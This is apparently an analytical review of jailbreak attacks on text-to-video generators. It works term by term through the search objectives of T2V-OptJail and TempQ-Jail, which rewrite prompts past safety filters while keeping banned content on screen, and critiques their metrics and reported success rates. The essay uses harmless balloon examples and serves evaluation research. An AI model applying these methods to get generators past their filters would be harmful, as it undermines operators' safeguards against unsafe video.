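DACA is a poor test of the blind spot because it doesn't optimise a score, so its results can't show how an image-style objective affects a search. Fang and colleagues measured whether its successes lasted, and most did. A proper test would run the same search twice, once with a score for a single frame and once with a score for the whole clip, and then label every frame of the videos each search selects. A harmless object such as a red balloon would serve as the banned content. Neither T2V-OptJail nor *TempQ-Jail* reports such a comparison, and direct measurements of flicker in videos from image-style attacks are very rare.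 The persistence test in *TempQ-Jail* gives only a pass or a fail, so a clip that flickers, one that drifts and one where the banned content appears once briefly could all fall into the same category.

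## The T2V-OptJail objective, term by term

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) first proposed the attack now called T2V-OptJail on 10 May 2025, in *Jailbreaking the Text-to-Video Generative Models*, as a search with no term for time. A version dated 17 June 2025 took the present name and added frame occupancy. The two versions are otherwise very similar, so it is easier to start with the older one.

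### Three terms in the May version

The search looks for the prompt with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{P'}\;\bigl[1-\cos(C(P),C(P'))\bigr]+\lambda F(P')+\beta\,\bigl(1-F(P')\bigr)\bigl[1-\cos\bigl(C(P),\,C(L(M(P')))\bigr)\bigr].$$

$P$ is the target description and $P'$ is a candidate rewording of it. $C$ is CLIP's text encoder, $M$ is the video generator and $L$ is the captioning model, so $L(M(P'))$ is a caption of the video generated from the candidate. $F(P')$ is 1 if the safety filter blocks the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set how much a block and a poorly matching video count toward the objective, and both equal 1 in the May experiments.

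Suppose an operator has banned the target description "a red balloon over a quiet street". A candidate has a CLIP similarity of 0.8 to it and passes the filter, and the caption of the resulting video has a similarity of 0.6. The loss is 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the filter had blocked the candidate, the loss would be 0.2 + 1 + 0 = 1.2. Liu and colleagues convert the loss to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and pass it to GPT-4o, which writes the next candidate.

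The first term compares two texts, so it takes little compute and is available even when no video exists. It only approximates the attacker's goal, since a prompt can stay close to the target description and still produce the wrong video. The text most similar to $P$ is $P$ itself, which the filter blocks. For blocked candidates the loss is $1-\cos(C(P),C(P'))+\lambda$, so of two blocked prompts, the one closer to the original scores better, although it's probably no closer to passing. Until a candidate passes the filter, the score gives no information about how to pass it, so the push to change the wording has to come from the instructions to the language model.

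$F$ is a yes-or-no value, and its definition doesn't distinguish between a prompt filter and an output filter, so a rejection by either adds the same penalty. The difference matters to an attacker because a prompt filter's rejection means the wording is at fault, whereas an output filter may have blocked a video after the generator produced exactly what the attacker wanted.

The factor $1-F(P')$ sets the caption term to zero when a prompt is blocked, since there is no video to caption. As a side effect, a blocked prompt gets the same caption loss as a video that matches perfectly, and only $\lambda$ counts against it.

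### The frame term in the June version

The June version scores each frame separately. Let $v_1,\dots,v_T$ be the frames of the video $M(P')$ and $I$ CLIP's image encoder. The jailbreak frame ratio, as Liu and colleagues call frame occupancy, is

$$r(P')=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\cos\bigl(C(P),\,I(v_t)\bigr)>\delta\bigr].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition inside the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is a similarity threshold. This is the occupancy formula from the balloon example, with each frame labeled by comparing its CLIP similarity to $\delta$.

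In outline, the full objective becomes

$$\min_{P'}\; w_1\,F(P')+w_2\,D(P')+w_3\,\bigl[1-r(P')\bigr],$$

where $D(P')$ stands for the mismatch in meaning, including the caption term, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive weights. The June version prints the caption term without the gate. Some convention must then cover blocked prompts, which still have no video. The all-black video that Liu and colleagues substitute when they average their results would also work during the search. A blocked prompt would then pay for the block and for the mismatched caption as well.

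Descriptions of the method give the frame term little attention. In the NeurIPS abstract, Liu and colleagues name two goals, evading the filter and preserving meaning, and don't mention frames. In *TempQ-Jail*, Fang and colleagues likewise summarise T2V-OptJail as a balance between evasion and intent. Their summary carries some weight because Jiayang Liu, first author on T2V-OptJail, also co-wrote *TempQ-Jail*.

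### Why the frame term rewards occupancy, not persistence

Like any occupancy score, $r$ does not depend on the order of the frames. The steady clip A and the flashing clip B both score 0.5, so $r$ does not steer the search toward A.

At very high values, though, occupancy forces persistence. If $m$ of $T$ frames match, the other $T-m$ frames can split them into at most $T-m+1$ separate runs, so the longest run has at least

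$$\left\lceil \frac{m}{T-m+1} \right\rceil$$

frames, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a 16-frame clip, 12 matching frames guarantee a run of only three, and 14 guarantee a run of five. It takes 15, an occupancy of 0.94, to guarantee the eight consecutive frames that clip A has with an occupancy of 0.5.

A search that raised $r$ to 1 would therefore produce clips that show the target content from beginning to end, so occupancy and persistence would coincide. But the search may not reach 1, because the frame term is only one part of a sum and the search stops after 20 rounds. If the best prompt found by then has an occupancy of 0.7, its frame score doesn't distinguish content that stays on screen from content that appears intermittently.

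### The missing threshold

The value of $r$ depends on the threshold $\delta$, which the main text of the June version doesn't give. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed CLIP similarity as a measure of how well a caption fits a picture, reports no negative similarities. *Faster Diffusion* (2023), on speeding up image generators, quotes a footnote from *CLIPScore* that puts typical values between roughly 0 and 0.4. A useful $\delta$ has to lie within that narrow range, between the similarity of frames that show the target and that of frames that don't.

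To see how much the choice matters, suppose a frame with the red balloon over the street has a similarity of 0.27 to the target description, and a frame of the empty street has a similarity of 0.18, which is well above zero because the description mentions a street. In clip C, where the balloon slowly becomes a lamp, suppose the similarity falls evenly from 0.27 to 0.18.

| Threshold δ | Clip A: first half | Clip B: every second frame | Clip C: becomes a lamp | Empty street |
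|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.15 every frame counts as a match, even frames of a street with no balloon, and at 0.30 none does. In both cases $r$ is the same for every clip in the table, so the frame term doesn't affect which prompt wins. Between these values the ranking depends on the threshold, and the drifting clip C scores higher than the steady clip A at 0.20 but lower at 0.25.

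Guessing the value of $\delta$ is risky for two reasons. First, according to *Faster Diffusion*, some papers multiply the cosine by 2.5 before reporting it, which turns a typical 0.3 into about 0.75. A threshold of 0.3 on that scale corresponds to a cosine of 0.12, which is low enough for the empty street to pass. Second, the distribution of similarities may differ between CLIP models, as *CLIPScore* warns about its own scaling, so a threshold that works for one model may not work for another. Reproducing the June attack would require the exact CLIP model as well as $\delta$.

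Using a single threshold $\delta$ for all targets is also a problem, because the test prompts range from gore to copyright and misinformation. A description of a visible object probably matches pictures of it better than a description of a false news story matches any picture of that story. If $\delta$ suits prompts about visible objects, frames for prompts about false news may rarely reach it. The frame term would then favor lasting content in some categories and have no effect in others.

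The usual CLIP score for a video doesn't use a threshold. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024), which presents a method for choosing between generators, defines it as the plain average of the similarities of all frames. Like a count, an average ignores the order of the frames. With the numbers above, clips A, B and C all average 0.225.

The two measures treat degree differently. Suppose a clip has four excellent frames with a similarity of 0.36 and 12 frames of empty street. Its average is also 0.225, but with $\delta=0.225$ its occupancy is only 0.25, half that of clip A. Occupancy is the better guide here for an attacker who wants content to fill the clip, because in that measure a few striking frames can't make up for many empty ones.

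The drawback is that near misses are not counted. If a rewording raises every frame of the empty street from 0.18 to 0.22, the average rises but the count stays at zero. GPT-4o gets feedback on its progress only through the score, so the frame term would give no sign that the new wording was an improvement.

### Resemblance is not harm

The frame term measures how closely a frame resembles the target description, not whether the frame is harmful. Resemblance and harm usually coincide because the descriptions come from a benchmark of malicious prompts. But a frame can resemble the description by showing the right place, people and lighting without the forbidden part, as the street without the balloon does at a low threshold. A frame can also be plainly unsafe without resembling the description. It then adds nothing to $r$, although the attack success rate still counts the video as a success.

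Fang and colleagues give separate yes-or-no judgments of hazard, intent and persistence. T2V-OptJail's frame term reduces all three to a single cosine per frame, which is automatic and takes little compute. But you can't tell from a low $r$ whether the content was harmless, off target or too brief, and these failures require different changes to the prompt.

The frame term works worst for events. Fang and colleagues give the example of a street theft in which someone approaches a pedestrian, reaches towards their clothing and walks away. No single scene need show a crime, but the three together do. If the threshold for counting a frame is strict, no frame resembles the description of a theft closely enough, and a clip that shows the whole event gets $r=0$. If the threshold is lenient, every frame with two people in a street may count, even in a clip where they merely pass each other.

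If the target description is "a red balloon deflates", a clip gets the same $r$ when played backwards, so a video of the balloon inflating could well get a perfect frame score of $r = 1$.

The benchmark's three categories about time make up 150 of the 700 test prompts. For these prompts, the frame term rewards individual frames that match the description, even though no single frame contains what the description refers to.

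### What the caption term adds

VideoLLaMA2, the captioning model, processes frames together, so its captions can describe events across the whole clip, such as a balloon shrinking, bursting or turning into a lamp. The caption term is therefore the only part of either objective that could reward the right event over the wrong one. It could also detect drift if the caption mentions the lamp.

It is less certain how much of this the score retains, because CLIP's text encoder reduces the caption to one embedding, which is then compared with another. "A red balloon deflates" and "a red balloon inflates" differ by one word, and the cosine similarity between their embeddings is probably high. Even if the captioner detects the difference, the comparison may largely erase it. Neither version tests the caption term on reordered clips, which would settle the matter.

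Captions tend to leave out how long an object stays on screen. "A red balloon floats over a street" is a fair summary of a clip that shows the balloon throughout, and also of clip A, where it disappears halfway. If the balloon appears in only two frames, the captioner might mention it or might miss it. The frame count measures this duration, since two frames of 16 give an occupancy of 0.125 and all 16 give 1.

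For a simple, steady scene, the two terms overlap almost completely. If the balloon hangs over the street throughout, the caption and every frame match the description, so the frame term mainly adds weight to what the caption term already measures. If the generator draws an empty street, both terms fall. They also use the same target description and CLIP text encoder, so an unusual phrase that CLIP represents badly would distort both.

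They come apart in the cases below, which assume a threshold between 0.18 and 0.27 and a competent captioner.

| Video | Caption term | Frame term |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon visible throughout | good | good |
| Balloon visible in 2 of 16 frames | uncertain | poor |
| Balloon inflates, though the target says it deflates | slightly worse than a correct clip | may be as good as a correct clip |
| Balloon flashes in every second frame | uncertain | middling |

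The caption term rewards the same similarity that Liu and colleagues report as one of their two metrics, so their search optimises a number they later use to judge how well the videos match. A higher similarity shows that the search worked. It's weaker evidence that a viewer would find the videos closer to the target description, because the search can also favour scenes that the captioner happens to describe in the right words.

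The scale of that metric is also puzzling. *CLIPScore* multiplies similarities between pictures and texts by 2.5, partly to bring them into line with similarities between two texts, which implies that text-to-text similarities are normally much higher. Yet the published averages for a comparison of two texts lie between 0.240 and 0.272, about the same as for a picture and its description. Blocked prompts must lower the averages because they count as black videos, but they can't fully explain the low values. On Open-Sora in the June version, the automatic judge rated 67.1% of attempts successful, and the average was still only 0.269. Poor captions could be the reason, or the calculation may differ from its description. Until the cause is known, it's hard to say how much a given improvement in the caption term means.

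### Averaging over reworded prompts

Both versions add a precaution to the search. GPT-4o writes several slightly reworded variants of each candidate, and the candidate's score becomes the average over itself and its variants. With $S$ for the score of one wording and $P'_1,\dots,P'_N$ for the variants, this is

$$\bar S(P')=\frac{1}{N+1}\Bigl(S(P')+\sum_{j=1}^{N}S(P'_j)\Bigr).$$

Liu and colleagues use five variants. In the May version, they explain that they need them because submitting the same prompt repeatedly produced both safe and unsafe videos. Generation starts from random noise, so one successful video may be luck, and a search that judges each prompt by a single video will tend to pick prompts that succeeded by chance.

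If the random variation between runs is independent and equally large for all six wordings, averaging reduces its standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 41%, of that for a single video. But the average describes the group of wordings, and the attacker will finally submit only one prompt. Suppose one prompt produces the balloon in 90% of runs while each of its five variants does so in 20%, for an average of 32%. If another prompt and its variants all manage 50%, the search selects that prompt, even though the first is far more reliable as written. Submitting one prompt six times would measure its reliability directly with the same number of videos.

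Liu and colleagues vary the words instead because they regard small changes in wording as a way to imitate small disturbances inside the model, so a prompt that still works when slightly reworded should be robust to both. This is a reasonable guess, but their ablation doesn't test it. The ablation compares success rates with and without the variants, but doesn't measure how often the chosen prompts gave the same result when submitted again. In the May version, the variants raised the automatically judged success rate by 2.7 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the generator. Some of that gain may come simply from more feedback, because the search with variants scores six wordings per round instead of one.

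The extra feedback requires many queries. If every wording is submitted once, twenty rounds of six wordings make 120 submissions for one target description, or 84,000 for all 700. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the heavy use of queries as a limitation. Fang and colleagues, by comparison, allow every attack ten queries.

Stability across runs and stability across frames are different properties, though both can be called consistency. A prompt that produces clip B on every run is perfectly stable across runs, but the balloon flashes in every clip. Another prompt might produce clips with the balloon in all 16 frames on half of its runs and in no frames on the other half. Each clip is steady, but which kind a run will produce is unpredictable. The average frame ratio is 0.5 for both prompts. Averaging over variants therefore doesn't make the frame term sensitive to frame order, and it adds a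 new ambiguity, since a middling average may mean that the balloon is missing from some frames of each clip or from some clips entirely.

Fang and colleagues fix the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, so that the same prompt always yields the same video. Their persistence test therefore covers only variation within a clip, and their results don't show whether a prompt would succeed again with different noise.

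The June version also seems to have a mistake in the selection rule. As printed, the formula picks the candidate that minimises an averaged loss, but that average is the same for every candidate, so the formula can't choose between them. The prose of the May version gives the rule that Liu and colleagues evidently intended, which is to calculate $\bar S$ for each prompt with its own variants and carry the prompt with the highest average into the next round.

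## How the goals are combined and what is traded away

A search needs one number for each candidate, so it has to combine its goals somehow. In the June version of T2V-OptJail, Liu and colleagues add them up. Let $s$ be the candidate's CLIP similarity to the target description, $c$ the caption's similarity to it, $r$ the frame occupancy, and $F$ equal to 1 if a filter blocks the candidate. With their chosen weights, the loss is

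$$L = 3F + (1-s) + 2(1-c) + (1-r).$$

This is a weighted sum, and whoever runs the search has to fix the weights in advance. Three other methods are common. A gate counts one goal only if the candidate has met another. In a product, a low value on any goal lowers the whole score. A Pareto front keeps the goals separate and leaves the choice between them until after the search.

### Two balloon prompts

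Suppose an operator has banned red balloons, and two reworded prompts both pass the filter. (They are unrelated to the clips A, B and C from earlier sections.) Prompt A has a prompt similarity of 0.9 and a caption similarity of 0.8, but the balloon appears in only a quarter of the frames. Prompt B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, and the balloon fills three quarters of the frames. Their losses are

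$$L_A = 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.25, \qquad L_B = 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 1.05,$$

so B wins. Without the frame term, A wins by 0.50 to 0.80. If the frame term has weight $\gamma$, the losses are $0.50+0.75\gamma$ and $0.80+0.25\gamma$, which are equal at $\gamma=0.6$. The June weight of 1 is above that, so here the frame term decides the winner. Since the numbers are invented, they show that the term can do this, but not how often it does.

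The weights also determine how much of a gain in one goal offsets a loss in another. One more matching frame in a 16-frame clip lowers the loss by 0.0625, the same as a gain of 0.031 in caption similarity. In the June results, average caption similarity across three methods and four generators ranges only from 0.240 to 0.269. If the candidates for one target differed that little, a single extra frame would outweigh the entire range, even though the caption weight is twice the frame weight. Individual videos probably vary much more than these averages, so the real balance is unknown. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper about helping businesses choose between conflicting goals, makes the general point that numerical weights are hard to interpret when the goals have different scales.

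### A prompt that no weights can select

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) defines the Pareto front as the results that no other attainable result dominates. Prompts A and B are both on the front, since A is better on both similarities and B is better on occupancy.

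A prompt C with a prompt similarity of 0.84, a caption similarity of 0.74 and an occupancy of 0.45 would also be on the front, because it beats A on occupancy and B on both similarities. But no weighted sum with positive weights would select it. A's and B's scores average 0.85, 0.75 and 0.50, all better than C's. The average of their losses is therefore below C's loss for any positive weights, so at least one of A and B must have a lower loss than C.

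*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, gives two standard results for weighted sums. With positive weights, the winner is always on the front, but each point on the front is guaranteed to win under some choice of weights only if a convexity condition holds. When two losses are plotted against each other, points with equal weighted sums form a straight line, and the winner is the first point such a line touches as it moves out from the origin. If the front bulges away from the origin, the line touches one of the ends first. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a weighted sum can find only the two ends. Prompts are discrete, with no mixtures between them, so gaps like the one around C can easily occur.

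Other rules can select C:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum without frames (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | A |
| Weighted sum with June weights (lower is better) | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.23 | B |
| Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | C |
| Product of the three scores (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.28 | B |

The third rule uses the June weights but scores each prompt by its largest weighted shortfall instead of the sum, then picks the prompt with the lowest score. Mathematicians call this a weighted Chebyshev score. According to *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026), it can describe the whole weak Pareto front even without convexity. "Weak" means that some of the points it finds may still allow an improvement on one goal without worsening the others.

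B has the highest product because A's low occupancy lowers its score. A product can select some balanced candidates that a sum misses. For example, if three candidates score (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) on two goals, no weighted sum selects the balanced one, but the plain product does, by 0.25 to 0.18. The product still misses some points on a front, including C here.

C is also the choice if we want the best caption match among prompts with an occupancy of at least 0.4. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* calls optimising one goal while setting limits on the rest the ε-constraint method. The image attack OptJail also takes this form, maximising similarity among prompts that pass the filters.

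Neither T2V-OptJail nor *TempQ-Jail* reports a Pareto front, so it's unclear how often a real search misses a prompt like C. Such misses might hardly change the attack success rate, because a lopsided winning prompt counts as much as a balanced one. A front would be more useful than the success rate to a team testing its own system, because it shows how much similarity is lost with each gain in duration. Reporting one would require no extra videos, since the search already scores every candidate it tries.

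### What a gate does to blocked prompts

Passing the filter has to be a condition, and a gate is one way to impose it. If passing were just another goal on a Pareto front, the target description itself would be on the front despite being blocked, because its similarity to itself is 1 and no rewording can score higher.

The May version's gate exempts blocked prompts from the caption penalty, which can make them score better than prompts that pass. With both weights equal to 1, the blocked original prompt has a loss of exactly 1, while a prompt that passes has a loss of $2-s-c$, where $s$ is its prompt similarity and $c$ is its caption similarity. The passing prompt scores worse whenever $s+c<1$. If its caption similarity is 0.27, close to the May average on Open-Sora, its prompt similarity must exceed 0.73 to beat the original. Liu and colleagues score the original prompt first and return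 the highest-scoring prompt, so in principle the search could end with the prompt it started from.

The June version has no gate, but its heavier penalty can do the same job better. Suppose a black video stands in for a blocked one during the search. A blocked prompt then has a loss of at least 4, with 3 for the block and 1 for having no matching frames. If the similarities lie between 0 and 1, a prompt that passes has a loss of at most 4, so no blocked prompt can beat it. According to Emmerich and Deutz, a penalty is usually meant to make any candidate that breaks a constraint score worse than every candidate that respects it.

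### The trade-off on Open-Sora

In tests on Open-Sora, Liu and colleagues varied one weight at a time. A heavier block penalty raised the attack success rate but lowered the similarity between captions and target descriptions, while a heavier caption weight did the reverse. Both versions of the paper report this pattern. In the May version, the weights ranged from 0.4 to 1.6, and the plot axes run from 60% to 70% for success and from 0.26 to 0.28 for similarity, so the changes were modest.

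These are partly the same finding. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which prompt ranks first, so raising the block penalty is equivalent to lowering every other weight proportionally.

The block penalty adds nothing to the loss of a prompt that passes, but it probably reduces similarity because the search averages the loss over each candidate and its five variants. With a penalty of 3, each blocked prompt among the six adds at least 0.5 to the average loss, as much as losing 0.25 in caption similarity across all six, or half of the matching frames. The search would then favour prompts whose variants also pass, and these are probably further from the target description. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

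The true loss of similarity may be larger than the drop in the averages. Black videos stand in for blocked prompts and probably lower the average, so getting more prompts past the filter should by itself raise it. If a heavier penalty did let more prompts through and the average still fell, the returned videos must have matched less well.

Liu and colleagues say they varied the frame weight, but they give no result for it in the main text. So they report the trade-off between passing the filter and matching the description, but not what the search gives up to make the content last longer.

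### A sum inside a product

*TempQ-Jail* combines a product with a sum. Fang and colleagues prepare 40 candidates for each target and rank them before generating any video, because they allow only ten submissions. Their ranking score is

$$U = p\,(0.30\,i + 0.25\,h + 0.25\,d) + 0.10\,u.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of passing the prompt filter, $i$ measures how well the candidate preserves the original intent, $h$ is the predicted risk of harmful visual content, and $d$ is the predicted persistence. The last term, $u$, measures how much five prediction models disagree and gives uncertain candidates a small bonus.

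The chance of passing works as a soft gate. Unlike in the May version of T2V-OptJail, it multiplies a reward, so a candidate that is likely to be blocked loses credit for everything inside the brackets.

Inside the brackets, a high value on one prediction can make up for a low value on another. Suppose two more balloon prompts, D and E, each have a 0.9 chance of passing, and the models' predictions match for both, so $u$ is 0. D scores 0.9 for intent, 0.9 for showing the balloon and 0.1 for persistence, while E scores 0.6 on all three. The ranking scores are 0.468 for D and 0.432 for E, so D goes first.

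The strict success test doesn't allow this compensation. It multiplies four yes-or-no results for passing, harmful content, intent and persistence, so a single "no" makes the result zero. If we treat the predictions as independent probabilities, D would pass the test 7% of the time and E 19%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the intent score is a similarity and the conditions aren't independent. But they show how the ranking can place a prompt above one that is more likely to succeed under the paper's own definition.

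Ranking by a product has drawbacks. The success test itself would be useless for ranking because it gives zero to both a near miss and a complete failure. A product of predicted probabilities would distinguish them, but one prediction wrongly close to zero could push a good candidate to the bottom. Such errors are likely because Fang and colleagues trained their prediction models on only 450 examples, and a sum limits the effect of any single error.

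The exact weights also matter less than they appear to in the formula, because Fang and colleagues add random noise to each score before ranking. They say the noise causes only limited reordering among candidates with similar scores, but its standard deviation is about 0.13, and the part of the score that comes from the main predictions can't exceed 0.80. With this noise, D would rank ahead of E only 59% of the time.

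The ablation removes whole modules of the method, never just the persistence prediction, so it can't show how much that prediction contributes to the ranking.

### What an average over frames hides

*RunawayEvil* (2025), a CVPR 2026 paper, presents an attack on image-to-video models, which animate a starting picture according to a prompt. A language model rates each resulting frame from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe), and these scores are aggregated into a toxicity score for the clip. The frame scores keep more detail than T2V-OptJail's yes-or-no labels, though how much of it survives in the clip's score depends on the aggregation. They also measure harm directly rather than resemblance to a description.

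If the aggregate is an average, a 16-frame clip with two frames scored 5 and 14 scored 1 gets 1.5, the same as a 16-frame clip with eight frames scored 2 and eight scored 1. The first clip has a short burst of severe content, while the second contains nothing worse than mildly sensitive material. Using the maximum score would distinguish them, since it is 5 for the first clip and 2 for the second.

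Averaging frame scores can hide harmful content even when it fills half the clip. A clip that scores 3 throughout has the same average as one that scores 5 for half its frames and 1 for the other half. If only scores of 4 and above count as harmful, the occupancy (the share of frames that are harmful) is 0 for the first clip and 0.5 for the second. An average also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the descriptions of the levels don't justify. Like occupancy, it ignores the order of the frames.

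Another limitation is that the judge is instructed to evaluate only what is visible and not to infer events beyond it. This guards against imagined harm, but it may also lead the judge to miss an event that becomes clear only from the sequence.

The choice of judge also affects the toxicity score. For *RunawayEvil*'s attack on the video model Wan, starting from pictures in the COCO2017 collection, three language models acting as judges gave average scores of 3.18, 3.72 and 4.05 on a five-level scale.

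The toxicity score is used to evaluate finished attacks. The reward that guides the search combines a verdict on the clip with penalties for openly harmful wording and for visible changes to the starting picture. A heavier wording penalty slightly lowered the attack success rate, as expected from a trade-off, but a heavier picture penalty raised it moderately. Giving one goal more weight doesn't always worsen the result on another, so the effect of T2V-OptJail's frame weight can't be predicted from its formula alone.

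## Whether the frame term raises attack success

The June version of T2V-OptJail, which includes the frame term, had the highest success rate on all four systems in its published tests. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and human viewers separately judge the videos for 700 prompts from T2VSafetyBench. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first as judged by GPT-4o and then by the viewers.

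| | DACA | Benchmark's own prompts | May version, no frame term | June version, frame term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 1.5 | 14.6 / 15.9 | 47.7 / 50.6 | 53.6 / 55.0 | 55.9 / 57.6 |
| Luma 1.0 | 10.3 / 11.1 | 32.9 / 37.9 | 40.3 / 43.7 | 43.0 / 46.7 |
| Kling 1.0 | 7.3 / 6.1 | 29.3 / 26.7 | 34.7 / 33.0 | 37.9 / 36.1 |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 22.3 / 24.0 | 55.7 / 58.7 | 64.4 / 66.3 | 67.1 / 68.7 |

All four systems date from 2024. By July 2026, Peng and colleagues were testing attacks on newer ones such as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The systems' age matters less for judging the frame term, because that means comparing two searches on the same systems.

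At NeurIPS, Liu and colleagues repeated the headline claim from June, an improvement over the best existing method of 11.4% as judged by GPT-4o and 10.0% as judged by the viewers. Both figures are percentage points and come from Open-Sora alone. On the three commercial systems, the lead over the benchmark's own prompts was 7.0 to 10.1 points. Across all four systems, the lead averaged 9.6 points as judged by GPT-4o and 8.8 as judged by the viewers.

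Liu and colleagues also used Open-Sora to choose the weights and the number of search rounds, and they assembled its filters themselves. The settings may therefore suit Open-Sora better than the other three systems. They don't say whether they used separate prompts for tuning and for the final test.

### What the search adds to the benchmark prompts

The May version highlighted a much larger figure, a 39-point improvement on Pika. That improvement is over DACA, a weak baseline that did worse than the benchmark's unmodified prompts on every system.

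The benchmark's prompts are a better comparison, but Liu and colleagues apparently submitted them unchanged, without any search to improve them, while their own attack could make up to 120 submissions for each target. Peng and colleagues consider such heavy querying infeasible against real services. Much of the attack's lead may come from using feedback over that many attempts, regardless of which terms its score includes.

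Many of the benchmark prompts also worked without rewording. The paper defines the attack for prompts that a filter blocks, but on Open-Sora 390 of the 700 original prompts passed the filters and produced unsafe videos. The June attack succeeded on 470. If those include all 390 original successes, the attack converted 80 of the 310 failures, or 26%. The same calculation gives 16% on Pika, 15% on Luma and 12% on Kling.

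These shares measure the attack's ability to get past a refusal or a harmless result better than the success rates do, but they depend on the assumption that the search never replaced a working prompt with one that failed.

### More than one change between May and June

The May version has no frame term, so the obvious way to look for an effect is to compare it with the June version. When GPT-4o judged the attacks, success rose by 2.3 points on Pika, 2.7 on Luma, 3.2 on Kling and 2.7 on Open-Sora. When the viewers judged them, it rose by 2.4 to 3.1 points. The average similarity between captions and target descriptions fell by 0.002 to 0.004, including a drop from 0.272 to 0.269 on Open-Sora.

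But Liu and colleagues changed other parts of the objective. They raised the weight on being blocked from 1 to 3 and the weight on the caption from 1 to 2. They also dropped the gate that switched off the caption term for blocked prompts.

A heavier block penalty could produce this pattern without the frame term. When Liu and colleagues varied only that penalty on Open-Sora, success rose and similarity fell, as they did between the two versions. Several settings changed between those versions, so comparing them doesn't show that the frame term caused the gain.

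The frame term's effect on Open-Sora could be larger or smaller than the observed gain of 2.7 points. In the same series of tests, a heavier caption weight lowered success, so doubling it may have lowered the June version's success and hidden part of the frame term's contribution. The frame term could also have contributed nothing, or even reduced success slightly, if the block penalty raised success enough to produce the gain.

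Most of the attack's lead over the benchmark's prompts doesn't depend on a term for time. With GPT-4o as the judge, the May version already led by 5.4 to 8.7 points. Its average lead was 6.9 points, compared with 9.6 for the June version.

The figures for DACA and the benchmark's prompts are identical to the last decimal in both versions, so Liu and colleagues probably didn't rerun those tests. If one of the companies had loosened its filters between the two sets of runs, the June attack would look better than the May attack for that reason alone. This can't explain the gain on Open-Sora, a fixed release that the researchers could run themselves. But their description of the output filter used with Open-Sora changed slightly. In May they wrote that it checked one frame per second, and in June only that it checked sampled frames.

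### A bigger gain from averaging over variants

Liu and colleagues average each candidate's score with the scores of five reworded variants. Both versions include an ablation that compares the search with and without these variants. The following table shows GPT-4o's judgments.

| | Pika | Luma | Kling | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, without variants | 49.8 | 35.7 | 32.0 | 59.2 |
| May, with variants | 53.6 | 40.3 | 34.7 | 64.4 |
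| June, without variants | 51.7 | 37.9 | 34.4 | 61.1 |
| June, with variants | 55.9 | 43.0 | 37.9 | 67.1 |

In June, the variants raised the attack success rate by 3.5 to 6.0 points. On each of the four systems, they added more than the whole revision of the objective did. The June search without variants therefore did worse than the May search with them, even though the May objective had no frame term.

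The variants also raised similarity, by 0.002 to 0.003 in June, whereas the revision lowered it. The variants therefore improved both published measures, but they used many more queries.

The table also allows a comparison of May and June without the variants, in which the revised objective still gained 1.9 to 2.4 points. This is useful because the block penalty then has a much more limited role. Each candidate is a single wording that either passes or doesn't, and the penalty is zero for every wording that passes, so raising the penalty can't change the order of those wordings.

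The frame term can, however, stop a blocked prompt from ranking above one that passes. The May objective allowed this, and the June weights prevent it if a black video stands in for the one a blocked prompt fails to produce. A gain of 1.9 to 2.4 points is 13 to 17 of the 700 prompts. If the May search returned a blocked prompt in about one case in 50, that would account for the gain, and the improvement would have come from fixing a flaw in the old score rather than from temporal consistency.

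The similarity figures fit this explanation less well. Replacing a black video with a real one should raise average similarity, even if the match is poor, but without variants the average fell by 0.001 to 0.003. GPT-4o is given the scores, and a blocked prompt scores much lower under the June weights, which may have led it to write more cautious prompts that strayed further from the original. The frame term could also have pulled the search away from prompts with the best captions. The differences are only a few thousandths, and the figures are published to three decimals, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

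### The categories about time

The gain wasn't concentrated in the benchmark's three categories about time, as it might have been if the frame term made the attack better at harm that unfolds over time. The table shows the change from May to June in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Category | Pika | Luma | Kling | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential action | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dynamic variation | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
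| Coherent context | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All 14 categories | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

(Kling's gain is 3.1 here instead of 3.2 because the category scores avoid a rounding step.)

The three categories gained 2.3 points on average, against 2.7 for all 14. By the viewers' judgment, the averages were 2.5 and 2.8. These results show no sign of an extra benefit in the three categories, but the shortfall is too small to interpret, since with 50 prompts per category, one prompt changes a category's score by two points.

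Even if the frame term worked as intended, it may have added little in these categories because it scores each frame separately.

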